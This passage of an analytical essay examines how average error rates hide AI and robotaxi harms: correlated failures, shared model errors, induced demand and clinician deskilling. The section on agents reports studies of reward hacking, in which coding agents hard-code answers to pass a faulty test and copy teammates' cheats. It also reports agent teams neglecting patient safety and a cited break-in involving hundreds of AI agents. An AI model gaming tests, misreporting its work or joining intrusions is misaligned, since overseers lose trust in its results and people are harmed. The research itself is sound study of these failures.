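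The robotaxi failures in school zones probably have a common cause. A regulator could bar robotaxis from those zones until the company fixed it, which would keep most of the benefit of the deployment. A regulator who saw only the average error rate would not know who was being harmed or that this remedy was available.

In a harder case from Koopman, robotaxi riders face no risk of death, but the risk to pedestrians triples. American drivers killed 7,522 pedestrians in 2022, so about 22,600 would die, though total deaths would still fall by more than 40%. This case has no single defect to repair. A person who did not know whether they would be a rider or a pedestrian would have reason to choose the lower total. But the pedestrians in Koopman's example know they won't be riders because they cannot afford robotaxis, and they take on extra risk for other people's benefit. Counting deaths by group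 reveals this conflict, but it does not settle whether saving more lives justifies shifting risk onto pedestrians.

Group averages don't answer every objection to a safer machine either. Koopman's *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a further variant in which deaths fall from 40,000 to 40, but all 40 are horrific and of a kind no human driver would cause. If the victims are a cross-section of the public, every group is far safer. Koopman still expects bad headlines, because people judge each crash by whether they would have avoided it themselves. He grants that there might be a case for accepting the 40 deaths. That case seems overwhelming, and the prospect of bad headlines is a weak reason to let 39,960 more people die.

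### Failures that come together

Failures can also cluster in time. Suppose a system is used n times, each use fails with probability p, and the correlation between any two uses is ρ. When ρ is 0, a failure in one use doesn't change the probability of failure in another, and when ρ is 1, all the uses succeed or fail together. The expected number of failures is np in both cases.

The correlation changes the variance, which measures how far the number of failures strays from its average. Each use contributes p(1 − p), and each ordered pair of uses contributes ρp(1 − p). There are n uses and n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so

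variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Suppose a system is used 1,000 times a day and each use has a 1% chance of failing. It averages 10 failures a day. If failures are uncorrelated, the variance is 9.9 and the standard deviation is about 3, so almost every day has between 1 and 19 failures. If the correlation between failures is ρ = 0.1, the variance is 100.9 times as large, about 999, and the standard deviation is about 32.

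A standard deviation of 32 around an average of 10 failures a day means that many days have few failures and a few days have very many. For example, there could be no failures on ten days out of eleven and 110 on the eleventh. If the failures are stranded cars, a city that can tow 20 a day will have too few tows less than once a year when failures are independent, but every eleventh day when they follow this pattern.

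A long safety record may prove little if errors are correlated. If the correlation between errors on any two uses is ρ, then n uses are as informative about the error rate p as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent uses. For 1,000 uses with ρ = 0.1, that is about 10 independent uses. The margins of error on Waymo's crash rate assume that crashes are independent, which is reasonable for ordinary collisions because a crash in Phoenix is seldom related to one in San Francisco.

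Failures among Waymo's cars were not independent during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, which began with a fire at a substation and affected nearly a third of the city. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and cars waited in the road.

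Waits keep growing when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. In a hypothetical case where staff can answer 10 requests a minute, hardly anyone waits if 8 arrive each minute at a steady pace. If 20 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 10 a minute, and a car that asks for help after an hour will wait another hour. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has for each car, according to SFCTA, San Francisco's transport planning authority.

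The best account of the consequences is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with the state regulator. It cites Waymo's count of 829 cars in the affected area and 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, nearly two per car. In 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to fetch it. SFCTA misreported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is more than Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet of about 1,000, as reported in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

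One stalled car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers rang Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Stanford CIS, a centre for technology law, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a street could require moving them in the right order. That is hard for a control system that treats each car separately.

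A crash rate would miss nearly all of this, because a parked car can block an ambulance without hitting anything. Human drivers got stuck too, and SFMTA admits that it cannot cleanly separate the robotaxis' effects from those of the power cut. But the robotaxis, unlike human drivers, waited for the same control room at dark junctions. One advantage of this shared design is that Waymo could respond with a software update for the whole fleet.

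### Whether different models fail on different cases

Buying from several suppliers is the obvious protection against a shared failure, but it works only if the suppliers' systems go wrong on different cases. Suppose a hospital uses a second AI model to check the first, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If the errors have a correlation of 0.4, both are wrong in

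0.1² + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 4.6%

of cases, so the second model catches little more than half of the first one's mistakes.

Language models from different companies appear to share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

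A correlation of 0.4 is realistic, at least for small models. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on questions that invite common misconceptions. The average correlation between errors was 0.68 for two copies of the same model and 0.40 for two different models. Using the bracketed term from the variance formula, they calculated that ten copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.40 are equivalent to about 2.2, and adding more could never raise that above 2.5.

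Begin and colleagues trace part of the similarity to training. When developers trained one model further to give answers people prefer, the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80. The questions may inflate all these figures, because models trained on the same internet text will have picked up the same misconceptions.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations for larger commercial models, from 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Part of this correlation comes from calculating error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular mistake.

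Whether models are too correlated depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models. Models may look alike simply because they all get the hard questions wrong. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the data that Kim and colleagues had used, allowing for the difficulty of each question. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative.

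But Jo and colleagues also found a problem with their own correction for difficulty. They had to infer difficulty from the models' answers, so a mistake that every model shares makes a question look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed almost unrelated to one another. Their similarity appeared only when the researchers added other companies' models, which did badly on different questions.

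For someone choosing a backup, how often two models fail on the same case matters more than the dispute over why they do. If both miss a tumour, the patient is no better off when the cause is a hard scan than when it is shared training data. The cause still matters for finding a better backup, since a radiologist may find different scans hard.

Some pairs of models share fewer errors than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how different 38 models were by testing how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to their writing. They then looked for shared wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of questions. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the least similar 0.086. Differences in the meaning of the models' writing were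 almost no use for predicting shared errors. The compression measure could help a buyer choose which models to pair, but even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would produce.

### Failures that spread between agents

So far each use has had a fixed chance of failing, even when failures happened together. But AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, often read each other's work, so one agent's failure can raise the chance that the next one fails.

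Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests. One test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by hard-coding the expected answer.

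In the model Vaid used most, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' code that showed whether the automatic tests had accepted or rejected each entry. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents who see a cheat in the record take it as permission and also learn a method that works, and that a rejection removes only the permission. The timing of warnings also mattered. After an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that carried no label, but 82% copied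 one that the tests had already accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and no entry carried a label. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents gave warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

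The experiments with planted records are strong evidence of cause, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw. They are weaker evidence of how often such outbreaks start in ordinary work, since Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task contained a test that a program could pass only by cheating. Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

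Agents can also do harm together even when each one does its own job properly. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was meant to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27, which at $4,000 each already costs $108,000, and the total for all 100 patients had to stay below $100,000.

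The agents had to choose between safety and cost, and teams tended to choose less safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. For the other four models, the gap ranged from 1 to 36 points. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. Neither a model's results as a single agent nor its team results on another task would have predicted these gaps.

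Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often than single agents did, and when they found that it endangered patients, they tried to fix it less often. On average across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. The difference shrank to 4 points when the researchers compared runs that were alike in whether any agent had tested the software, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

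That calculation may be biased, because the AI model that searched the transcripts for these behaviours already knew how each run had ended. Changing the team gave better evidence. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help, but the gap closed when the manager wrote a safety specification and made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system. The same remedy usually worked on the news task, though diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap there. All five models came from Anthropic.

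Large groups of agents have already done harm outside such experiments. The evaluator METR found that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### What a better per-use measure could add

A more detailed per-use comparison could fill many of these gaps. Companies could publish the number of failures beside the rate, and break both down by the groups most likely to be harmed. A hospital could run two models on the same scans and count how often both are wrong, instead of assuming that different brands make different mistakes. It could also test its radiologists on those scans.

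Agents have to be tested as a team. Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see one another's graded work, and the results of Srinivasan and colleagues suggest repeating the test for each kind of task and each way of organising the team. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) extend the point to ordinary software built from several parts. In their example, an employee tells a workplace chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. One component retrieves the employee's messages about deadlines, another classifies the case as a crisis, and the employer receives a formal report about a moment of stress. Testing each component separately could easily miss this problem.

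Evidence about shared triggers is the hardest to gather, because it has to be counted in events such as blackouts rather than in miles or journeys. Waymo's cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles but have been through very few large blackouts. A run of n trials without a failure rules out only failure rates above about 3/n, so a company would need 300 blackouts without a citywide jam to show that jams follow fewer than 1% of them. SFMTA instead wants regulators to make robotaxi companies write emergency plans and rehearse them with the city, with stricter demands on larger fleets. Rehearsals are a sensible substitute, but they can test only the emergencies that somebody has thought of.

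## How safer use can lead to more use

Even a detailed error rate cannot show how much people will use a system, and making something safer often makes people use it more. In travel, for example, induced demand arises when trips cost less, take less effort or seem less dangerous, because people then make trips that were not worthwhile before.

In San Francisco, many people pay more for a Waymo than for an Uber because they like the comfort and privacy. Zipper expects them to ride more often and farther if fares fall, much as drivers fill new motorway lanes. A commuter who can sleep on the way may also accept a job farther from home, and someone who is afraid to drive at night may start going out.

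### The break-even rule

Suppose a new system cuts harm per use by a fraction s, while use grows by a factor g. The part of total harm that comes from individual uses was V × r and is now gV × (1 − s)r. It has fallen only if g(1 − s) is less than 1, which means

g < 1/(1 − s)

In Zipper's example, self-driving cars are 20% safer than human drivers and expand total driving by 30%. Crashes then rise by 4%, because 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04. Driving could have grown by 25% before crashes increased, because 1/0.8 = 1.25.

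Zipper chose those numbers as an illustration, and Waymo's measured reduction in injury crashes is much larger, at 82%. With that reduction, driving would have to grow to about 5.6 times its current level (1/0.18) before injury crashes returned to their old level. Americans drive about 26 miles a day per resident, so they would have to drive about 146. If the 82% reduction held everywhere, induced demand would almost certainly not cancel it.

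The rule assumes that every mile becomes safer, which will not be true while robotaxis share the road with human drivers. Each robotaxi mile adds (1 − s)r of harm, and removes r only if a person would otherwise have driven it. Total harm therefore falls if the share of robotaxi miles that replace human driving is greater than 1 − s. This threshold is 80% for Zipper's hypothetical car and 18% for one that is 82% safer. A robotaxi mile that replaces a train journey adds almost as much harm as a new mile, because public transport causes very few injuries.

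Each kind of harm also has its own value of s. For deaths, Waymo's record so far suggests about 0.5, which would allow driving to double before deaths rose. But the true value could be zero or negative, in which case any growth in driving would add deaths.

### Miles with nobody aboard

Robotaxis also add miles by driving empty between passengers. The July 2026 report on New York, whose researchers later retracted its safety analysis, estimated how many. According to Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, a Waymo in California drives 1.71 miles for every mile with a passenger, and a ride-hail car in New York drives 1.49. The empty miles are therefore 0.71 and 0.49 per passenger mile. If robotaxis replaced ride-hail cars one for one, total miles would grow by a factor of

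1.71 / 1.49 ≈ 1.148

or 14.8%. Streetsblog NYC applied the 14.8% to empty driving alone, but that would rise by 45%.

Open Plans, the campaign group that helped to produce the report, shares a parent company with Streetsblog NYC, but the figure for Waymo doesn't seem exaggerated. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, analysed the company's filings to the Californian regulator, which cover 86 million miles up to December 2025. Waymo's cars had a passenger for 53.6% of those miles, which works out at 0.87 empty miles per passenger mile. By late 2025 the ratio had fallen to about 0.8.

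The comparison is weaker because the Waymo data come from California and the ride-hail data from New York. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that ordinary ride-hail cars drive more than 40% of their miles without a passenger, or at least 0.67 empty miles per passenger mile. New York's human drivers may be unusually efficient, and robotaxis might be more efficient there too.

Replacing New York's for-hire cars with robotaxis could increase driving. Waymo's cars in California spend an estimated 58% of their waiting time parked, and New York has far less room at the kerb. In one report's model, cutting that share to 33% raises empty driving by 37%. The robotaxis would then drive 1.97 miles per passenger mile, 32% more than the cars they replaced. Waymo replied that its empty driving is declining and that it has a strong reason to reduce it, because it owns its cars. It also dismissed the idea of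 replacing the city's whole for-hire fleet, since it has about 3,500 cars nationwide and New York has more than 100,000 for-hire drivers.

Empty miles threaten traffic flow more than safety. By the break-even rule, 14.8% more driving cancels only a 13% reduction in harm per mile. With the revised report's 62% reduction in injury crashes per mile, injury crashes per passenger mile would still fall by 56% (1.148 × 0.38 ≈ 0.44).

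### A week with a chauffeur

Most forecasts of how people will use self-driving cars rely on surveys or computer models. In *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*, Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022) instead observed people's actual travel. They gave 43 households around Sacramento, California, a chauffeur for 60 hours a week. Nine households had a chauffeur for two weeks and the rest for one. The chauffeur drove the household's own car and could run errands alone, as a self-driving car might. The researchers tracked the households' travel during the experiment and for a week before and after. The households still paid for petrol, tolls and parking, so the experiment mainly changed the effort of driving.

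The households' car travel rose by 60%. Trips with only the chauffeur aboard, such as when the car went home to avoid parking fees and came back later, made up 47.5% of the increase. Public transport trips fell by about 70%, though only nine households had been using it. Families with children increased their car travel by 18%, and retired people by 121%. *Projecting travelers into a world of self driving vehicles* describes a smaller pilot with 13 people near San Francisco, where travel in the chauffeured cars rose by 82%, compared with 114% in Sacramento.

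If people drove 60% more, total injuries would rise unless the cars were at least 37.5% safer per mile than human drivers. With cars that were 82% safer, injuries would still fall by 71%.

The 60% could be too high. Only 50 of the 862 invited households joined, and the pandemic stopped the last seven from taking part. Two-thirds of the participants said they couldn't wait for self-driving cars. A third said they moved some activities into the chauffeur week, though travel in the weeks before and after did not differ significantly. Excluding trips that began or ended outside the region, the increase was 44%.

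The estimate could also be too low. Seventy percent of participants said they would have used the car more if it had really been driverless, and some skipped late trips to spare the driver. The experiment lasted only a week or two, so it couldn't show whether people would move farther from work. It is a better guide to how much people would use a self-driving car they owned than one they hailed, because a fare discourages each extra ride.

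### Did ride-hailing cost lives?

The spread of Uber and Lyft through American cities made it much easier to get a ride. Barrios, Hochberg and Yi (2020), in *The Cost of Convenience*, studied 2,970 cities and towns from 2001 to 2016, of which 1,199 gained ride-hailing. They compared the change in road deaths after ride-hailing arrived with the change over the same period in places that did not yet have it. Ride-hailing was associated with about 3% more road deaths, including deaths of pedestrians. Miles driven, traffic delays and new car registrations also rose. The increase in deaths was larger where more people had used public transport, as one would expect if riders were switching from buses and trains.

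City Observatory's *Unsafe Uber?* objected that petrol prices fell sharply in 2014, just as ride-hailing was spreading, and that cheap petrol also encourages driving. Barrios and colleagues tested for petrol prices, however, and their result held. *Unsafe Uber?* also pointed out that rural death rates rose more than urban ones, even though few rural areas had ride-hailing. But it used deaths per mile, which need not rise if ride-hailing causes deaths by adding miles. A harder objection to answer is that deaths rose by no more on Friday and Saturday nights, when people use ride-hailing most, than during the rest of the week.

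A larger problem is that an arrival date is a poor measure of use. Anderson and Davis (2021), in *Uber and Alcohol-Related Traffic Fatalities*, obtained Uber's monthly trip counts by census tract. Whether Uber had arrived explained less than 3% of the variation in those counts. When they used arrival dates, as earlier studies had, none of their eight estimates differed significantly from zero. When they used trip counts, they found that ride-hailing had reduced American road deaths by 4.0% and alcohol-related road deaths by 6.1%. Marginal Revolution's *Uber and Traffic Fatalities* (2023) quotes a later version of the paper that puts the reduction at 5.4% in areas where Uber operates.

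Uber's staff made the final decision about which data to release, and the released data excluded New York and Seattle. New York is a serious omission because Barrios and colleagues found the largest increases in big cities with heavy use of public transport.

Morrison, Kirk and colleagues (2022), in *Ride-Hailing and Road Traffic Crashes*, reviewed studies from several countries and found the same disagreement. Some reported fewer deaths, some more and some no change. The reviewers suggest that the effect really differs from place to place. Ride-hailing can take drunk drivers off the road while adding traffic and endangering pedestrians.

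Marginal Revolution cites an estimate that legally drunk drivers pose 13 times the risk of sober ones. If a ride-hail driver is as safe as any sober driver and covers 1.49 miles for each passenger mile, as in New York, each passenger mile adds 1.49 times the risk of a sober driver's mile, while each mile of drunk driving avoided removes 13 times that risk. By this rough calculation, ride-hailing would save lives if more than 1.49/13, or about 11%, of its passenger miles replaced drunk driving, even if all the rest were new trips or came from the train.

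Anderson and Davis have the better evidence because they measured how much people used ride-hailing. It probably saved lives overall, though perhaps not in every city. Robotaxis could do the same if they attract people who would otherwise drive home drunk.

### Taking less care

*Risk compensation*, the tendency to take less care when protected, adds another multiplier to the break-even rule. If people take less care with a safer system and this multiplies the risk of each use by c, total harm falls only if g × c is less than 1/(1 − s). A system that is 20% safer loses its advantage if carelessness raises the risk of each use by 25%, even with no extra use.

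The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975, when he argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety features in cars by driving more dangerously. In his account, deaths outside cars offset the lives saved inside them. Later work has given the theory less support. The economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied American seat-belt laws in 2003 and found that wearing belts reduced deaths, with no significant evidence that it made drivers more careless.

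Robotaxi passengers can't drive carelessly, but they can still leave their seat belts off. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, suggested to Zipper that this could make robotaxi crashes deadlier than similar crashes in private cars. Earlier studies found that ride-hail passengers wear seat belts less often than people in private cars. Liu's suggestion is a hypothesis, but it gives another reason not to assume that deaths will fall as much as injuries.

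People may also drink more when they have a safe way home. In *Ridesharing and External-Cause Mortality*, Lennon, Saenz and Teltser (2024) linked the arrival of Uber's standard service to 2.01 extra deaths per quarter for every 100,000 people aged 18 to 45, an increase of about 10%. Most of these deaths involved alcohol or drugs. A crash rate would not include them.

That finding calls for caution because the effect is so large. It amounts to about eight deaths a year per 100,000 young adults, while the American road death rate for all ages is 11.5. Lennon and colleagues ran several checks on their result, but they relied on Uber's arrival dates, which are a poor measure of how much people used it. Overdose deaths were also rising in many parts of the country in those years for other reasons.

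### What the extra trips are worth

The obvious reply is that people make extra trips because they want to. The largest increase in the chauffeur experiment, 700%, came from an elderly person living with someone whose disability prevented them from driving. The disabled member had depended on public transport. With the chauffeur, their hour-long commute took half as long, and they travelled twice as far for social activities. An older participant in another household wrote that with a self-driving car she would "spend more time with friends". If a safety assessment counted only miles, these households would be the experiment's worst results.

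The reply is strongest when the person who benefits also bears the risk. Much of the harm from extra driving falls on other people, such as the pedestrians in Barrios and colleagues' study. They put the annual cost of the extra deaths at $5.3 billion to $13.2 billion. They also cite an estimate that Uber's standard service was worth $6.8 billion more to its riders in 2015 than they paid for it. Even if ride-hailing did raise deaths as they found, its benefits might come close to covering the cost, but some of the people hurt would not have shared in those benefits.

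Policy can discourage the least valuable uses without discouraging all use. Harb and colleagues recommend charges or limits on empty trips, with allowances for older people, disabled people and those on low incomes. Sending an empty car home to avoid a parking fee saves its owner some money but adds traffic for everyone else, so a charge on that trip would do much less harm than a charge on a disabled person's commute.

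### Cheaper AI

AI prices have fallen much faster than taxi fares. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, 2026) used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and found that the price of a given level of ability had fallen roughly a thousandfold. Models that anyone can download cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones.

How much this adds to use depends on the *price elasticity* of demand, roughly the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1%. In an earlier version of the paper, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated short-run elasticities just above one. They concluded that there was limited scope for a *Jevons paradox*, in which using a resource more efficiently increases the total amount consumed, as happened with coal when steam engines improved.

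But an elasticity of one still means much more use when the price falls. If the price halves, use doubles and total spending stays the same. Harm depends on the number of uses, not on spending, so harm per use would have to halve to keep total harm level. If the price fell by 90%, harm per use would have to fall by 90% too.

Fradkin reported in a 2025 talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab that the average price customers actually paid had stayed fairly flat. Many had evidently moved to better models instead of paying less for the old ones, so a thousandfold fall in price need not have caused a thousandfold rise in use. Better models should also make fewer mistakes, and the uses that become worthwhile only at low prices may be less important ones, such as summarising a routine email, where an error does little damage.

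A short-run price elasticity misses products that companies build only after prices have dropped, such as agents that call a model hundreds of times to finish one task. It also leaves out the effects on people who receive the output, such as employers flooded with job applications. To estimate the change in total harm, an evaluator would need to count new uses by type, because a million extra email summaries and a million extra medical answers carry very different risks.

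## How working with AI changes human skill and reliance

Wide use of an AI system changes its users' skills. Doctors who let software search for tumours get less practice at searching, and students who let software write their code may never learn to write it. If human performance falls for either reason, the system can outperform people by a wider margin without improving.

One of the clearest examples of deskilling comes from accountants who had relied on an automated accounting system, not AI, for more than a decade. The information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila published a study of them in 2018. When the accountants lost the system, they found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). Whether AI can weaken expert skills within months is much less certain, and most of the argument has been about colonoscopy.

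### The colonoscopy dispute

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers, so the rate is a good measure of skill. AI software can help by marking suspected growths on the screen.

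Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, reviewed records from four Polish clinics that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. Once introduced, the software switched on or off automatically according to the date. In the three months before its introduction, doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, on days when the software was off, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

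Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the software and paid less attention when working without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when software marked the growths.

A serious problem with the study is that the clinics became much busier during it. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that tired or hurried doctors would also find fewer growths. The new patients may have been different too. The fall remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of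 the patients had come for an examination. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can greatly affect how much they find.

Much of the fall came from a few doctors. The detection rate for the five women among the 19 doctors dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. Rates also fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest. These patterns could be *regression to the mean*, in which a group that has done unusually well, partly by luck, does less well the next time. They could also reflect a real loss of skill, since the best doctors had the most to lose.

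Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, list another objection, that two other measures did not fall significantly. The objection is weak for the number of adenomas found per examination, which fell 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportional drop as in the detection rate. It is stronger for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, because doctors found almost exactly as many per examination as before.

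Two other studies found no decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a single centre in Japan for three years. The centre installed AI software in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The study compared 4,712 patients, half of them examined with AI. Doctors who began with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving in examinations without AI. Those who began below 25% neither improved nor declined.

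Three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the result reassuring, but notes that some of the researchers had helped develop the software and that none of the doctors were beginners.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they had AI software, while they used it and after they lost it. Over 5,013 examinations, the researchers measured how often a doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

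| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. When Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, they found that those doctors did about as well after losing the software as before getting it. The experienced doctors' rates did not change significantly at any stage.

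The Norwegian trial is reassuring, but it could have missed a loss of skill. The less experienced doctors were still learning, so ordinary improvement might have offset any deskilling. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the software and may have mostly ignored it, which would have limited its effect on their skill. The margin of error for the experienced doctors also includes a fall to about 23%, a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

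Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work got worse, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Osmani doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits. But the Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, and their unaided detection did not get worse. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, classes the Polish result as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect. That seems right, because the only study to find a decline coincided with a near doubling of the clinics' workload.

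### When lost skill cancels the gain

If the Polish fall was real, its importance depends on how often doctors work without AI. Let A be the detection rate with AI, B the original rate without it and C the later rate without it. If a share q of examinations takes place without AI, the average detection rate after deployment is (1 − q)A + qC. The gain disappears when this average equals the original rate:

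(1 − q)A + qC = B

q = (A − B)/(A − C)

Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose that it does the same for doctors who start at 28.4%, so that A is 36.5%. Then

q = (36.5 − 28.4)/(36.5 − 22.4) = 8.1/14.1 ≈ 57%

The overall detection rate would rise unless doctors did more than 57% of examinations without AI. If the software were unavailable for one examination in 20, it would be 35.8%, well above the original.

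In the study, the Polish doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients on days when the software was on, down from 28.4% before it arrived. With these figures, the formula instead gives a negative q, which means there was no gain to cancel. Even if the doctors had used AI for every patient, they would have found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before. Across all 1,382 examinations in the second period, they found adenomas in 24.0%.

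That calculation assumes that doctors would still have found adenomas in 28.4% of patients without the software. If heavier workloads or different patients lowered detection both with and without AI, B should be lower, and the software may have helped after all. B should be the detection rate doctors would have had in early 2022 if the software had never been introduced, which nobody observed.

A falling human baseline can also make the results of a randomised trial misleading. A trial run only in the second period would have compared 25.3% with AI to 22.4% without it and reported a gain of 2.9 points. It would not have shown that both rates were lower than before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because some of their unaided doctors might already have been deskilled. If the pooled 8.1-point gain were measured entirely against deskilled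 doctors working at 22.4%, A would be only 30.5% and the break-even share would fall from 57% to 26%. Zhou replies that the suggestion is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

The break-even share is also lower if failures without AI do more damage. Suppose that an intensive-care unit has the same three success rates, but its software fails mostly in emergencies, when a missed diagnosis does ten times as much harm. The gain of 8.1 points on ordinary cases then has to outweigh ten times the loss of 6 points on the others, so

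q = 8.1/(8.1 + 10 × 6.0) ≈ 12%

The formula treats A as fixed too, although doctors need skill to notice what the software has missed. It also counts a tiny adenoma the same as a large one. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter about the Japanese study, Henry and East (2026) point out that doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, in groups of equal size. They suggest that the software may distract doctors by drawing attention to trivial growths. Okumura's team answers in *Reply to Henry and East* that these cancers averaged about 21 mm across, too large for the software to make much difference, and that the groups of patients probably differed in ways the matching had missed. The reply is plausible, but only a randomized trial could confirm it.

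### Learning with the answers to hand

A learner's failure to acquire a skill is easy to overlook because there is no earlier, better performance to compare it with. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of how people use AI mostly show them applying skills they already have, and reveal little about whether they are gaining new ones. An editorial quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* similarly warns that software could become a crutch for trainee doctors, hiding their weaknesses until they have to work without it.

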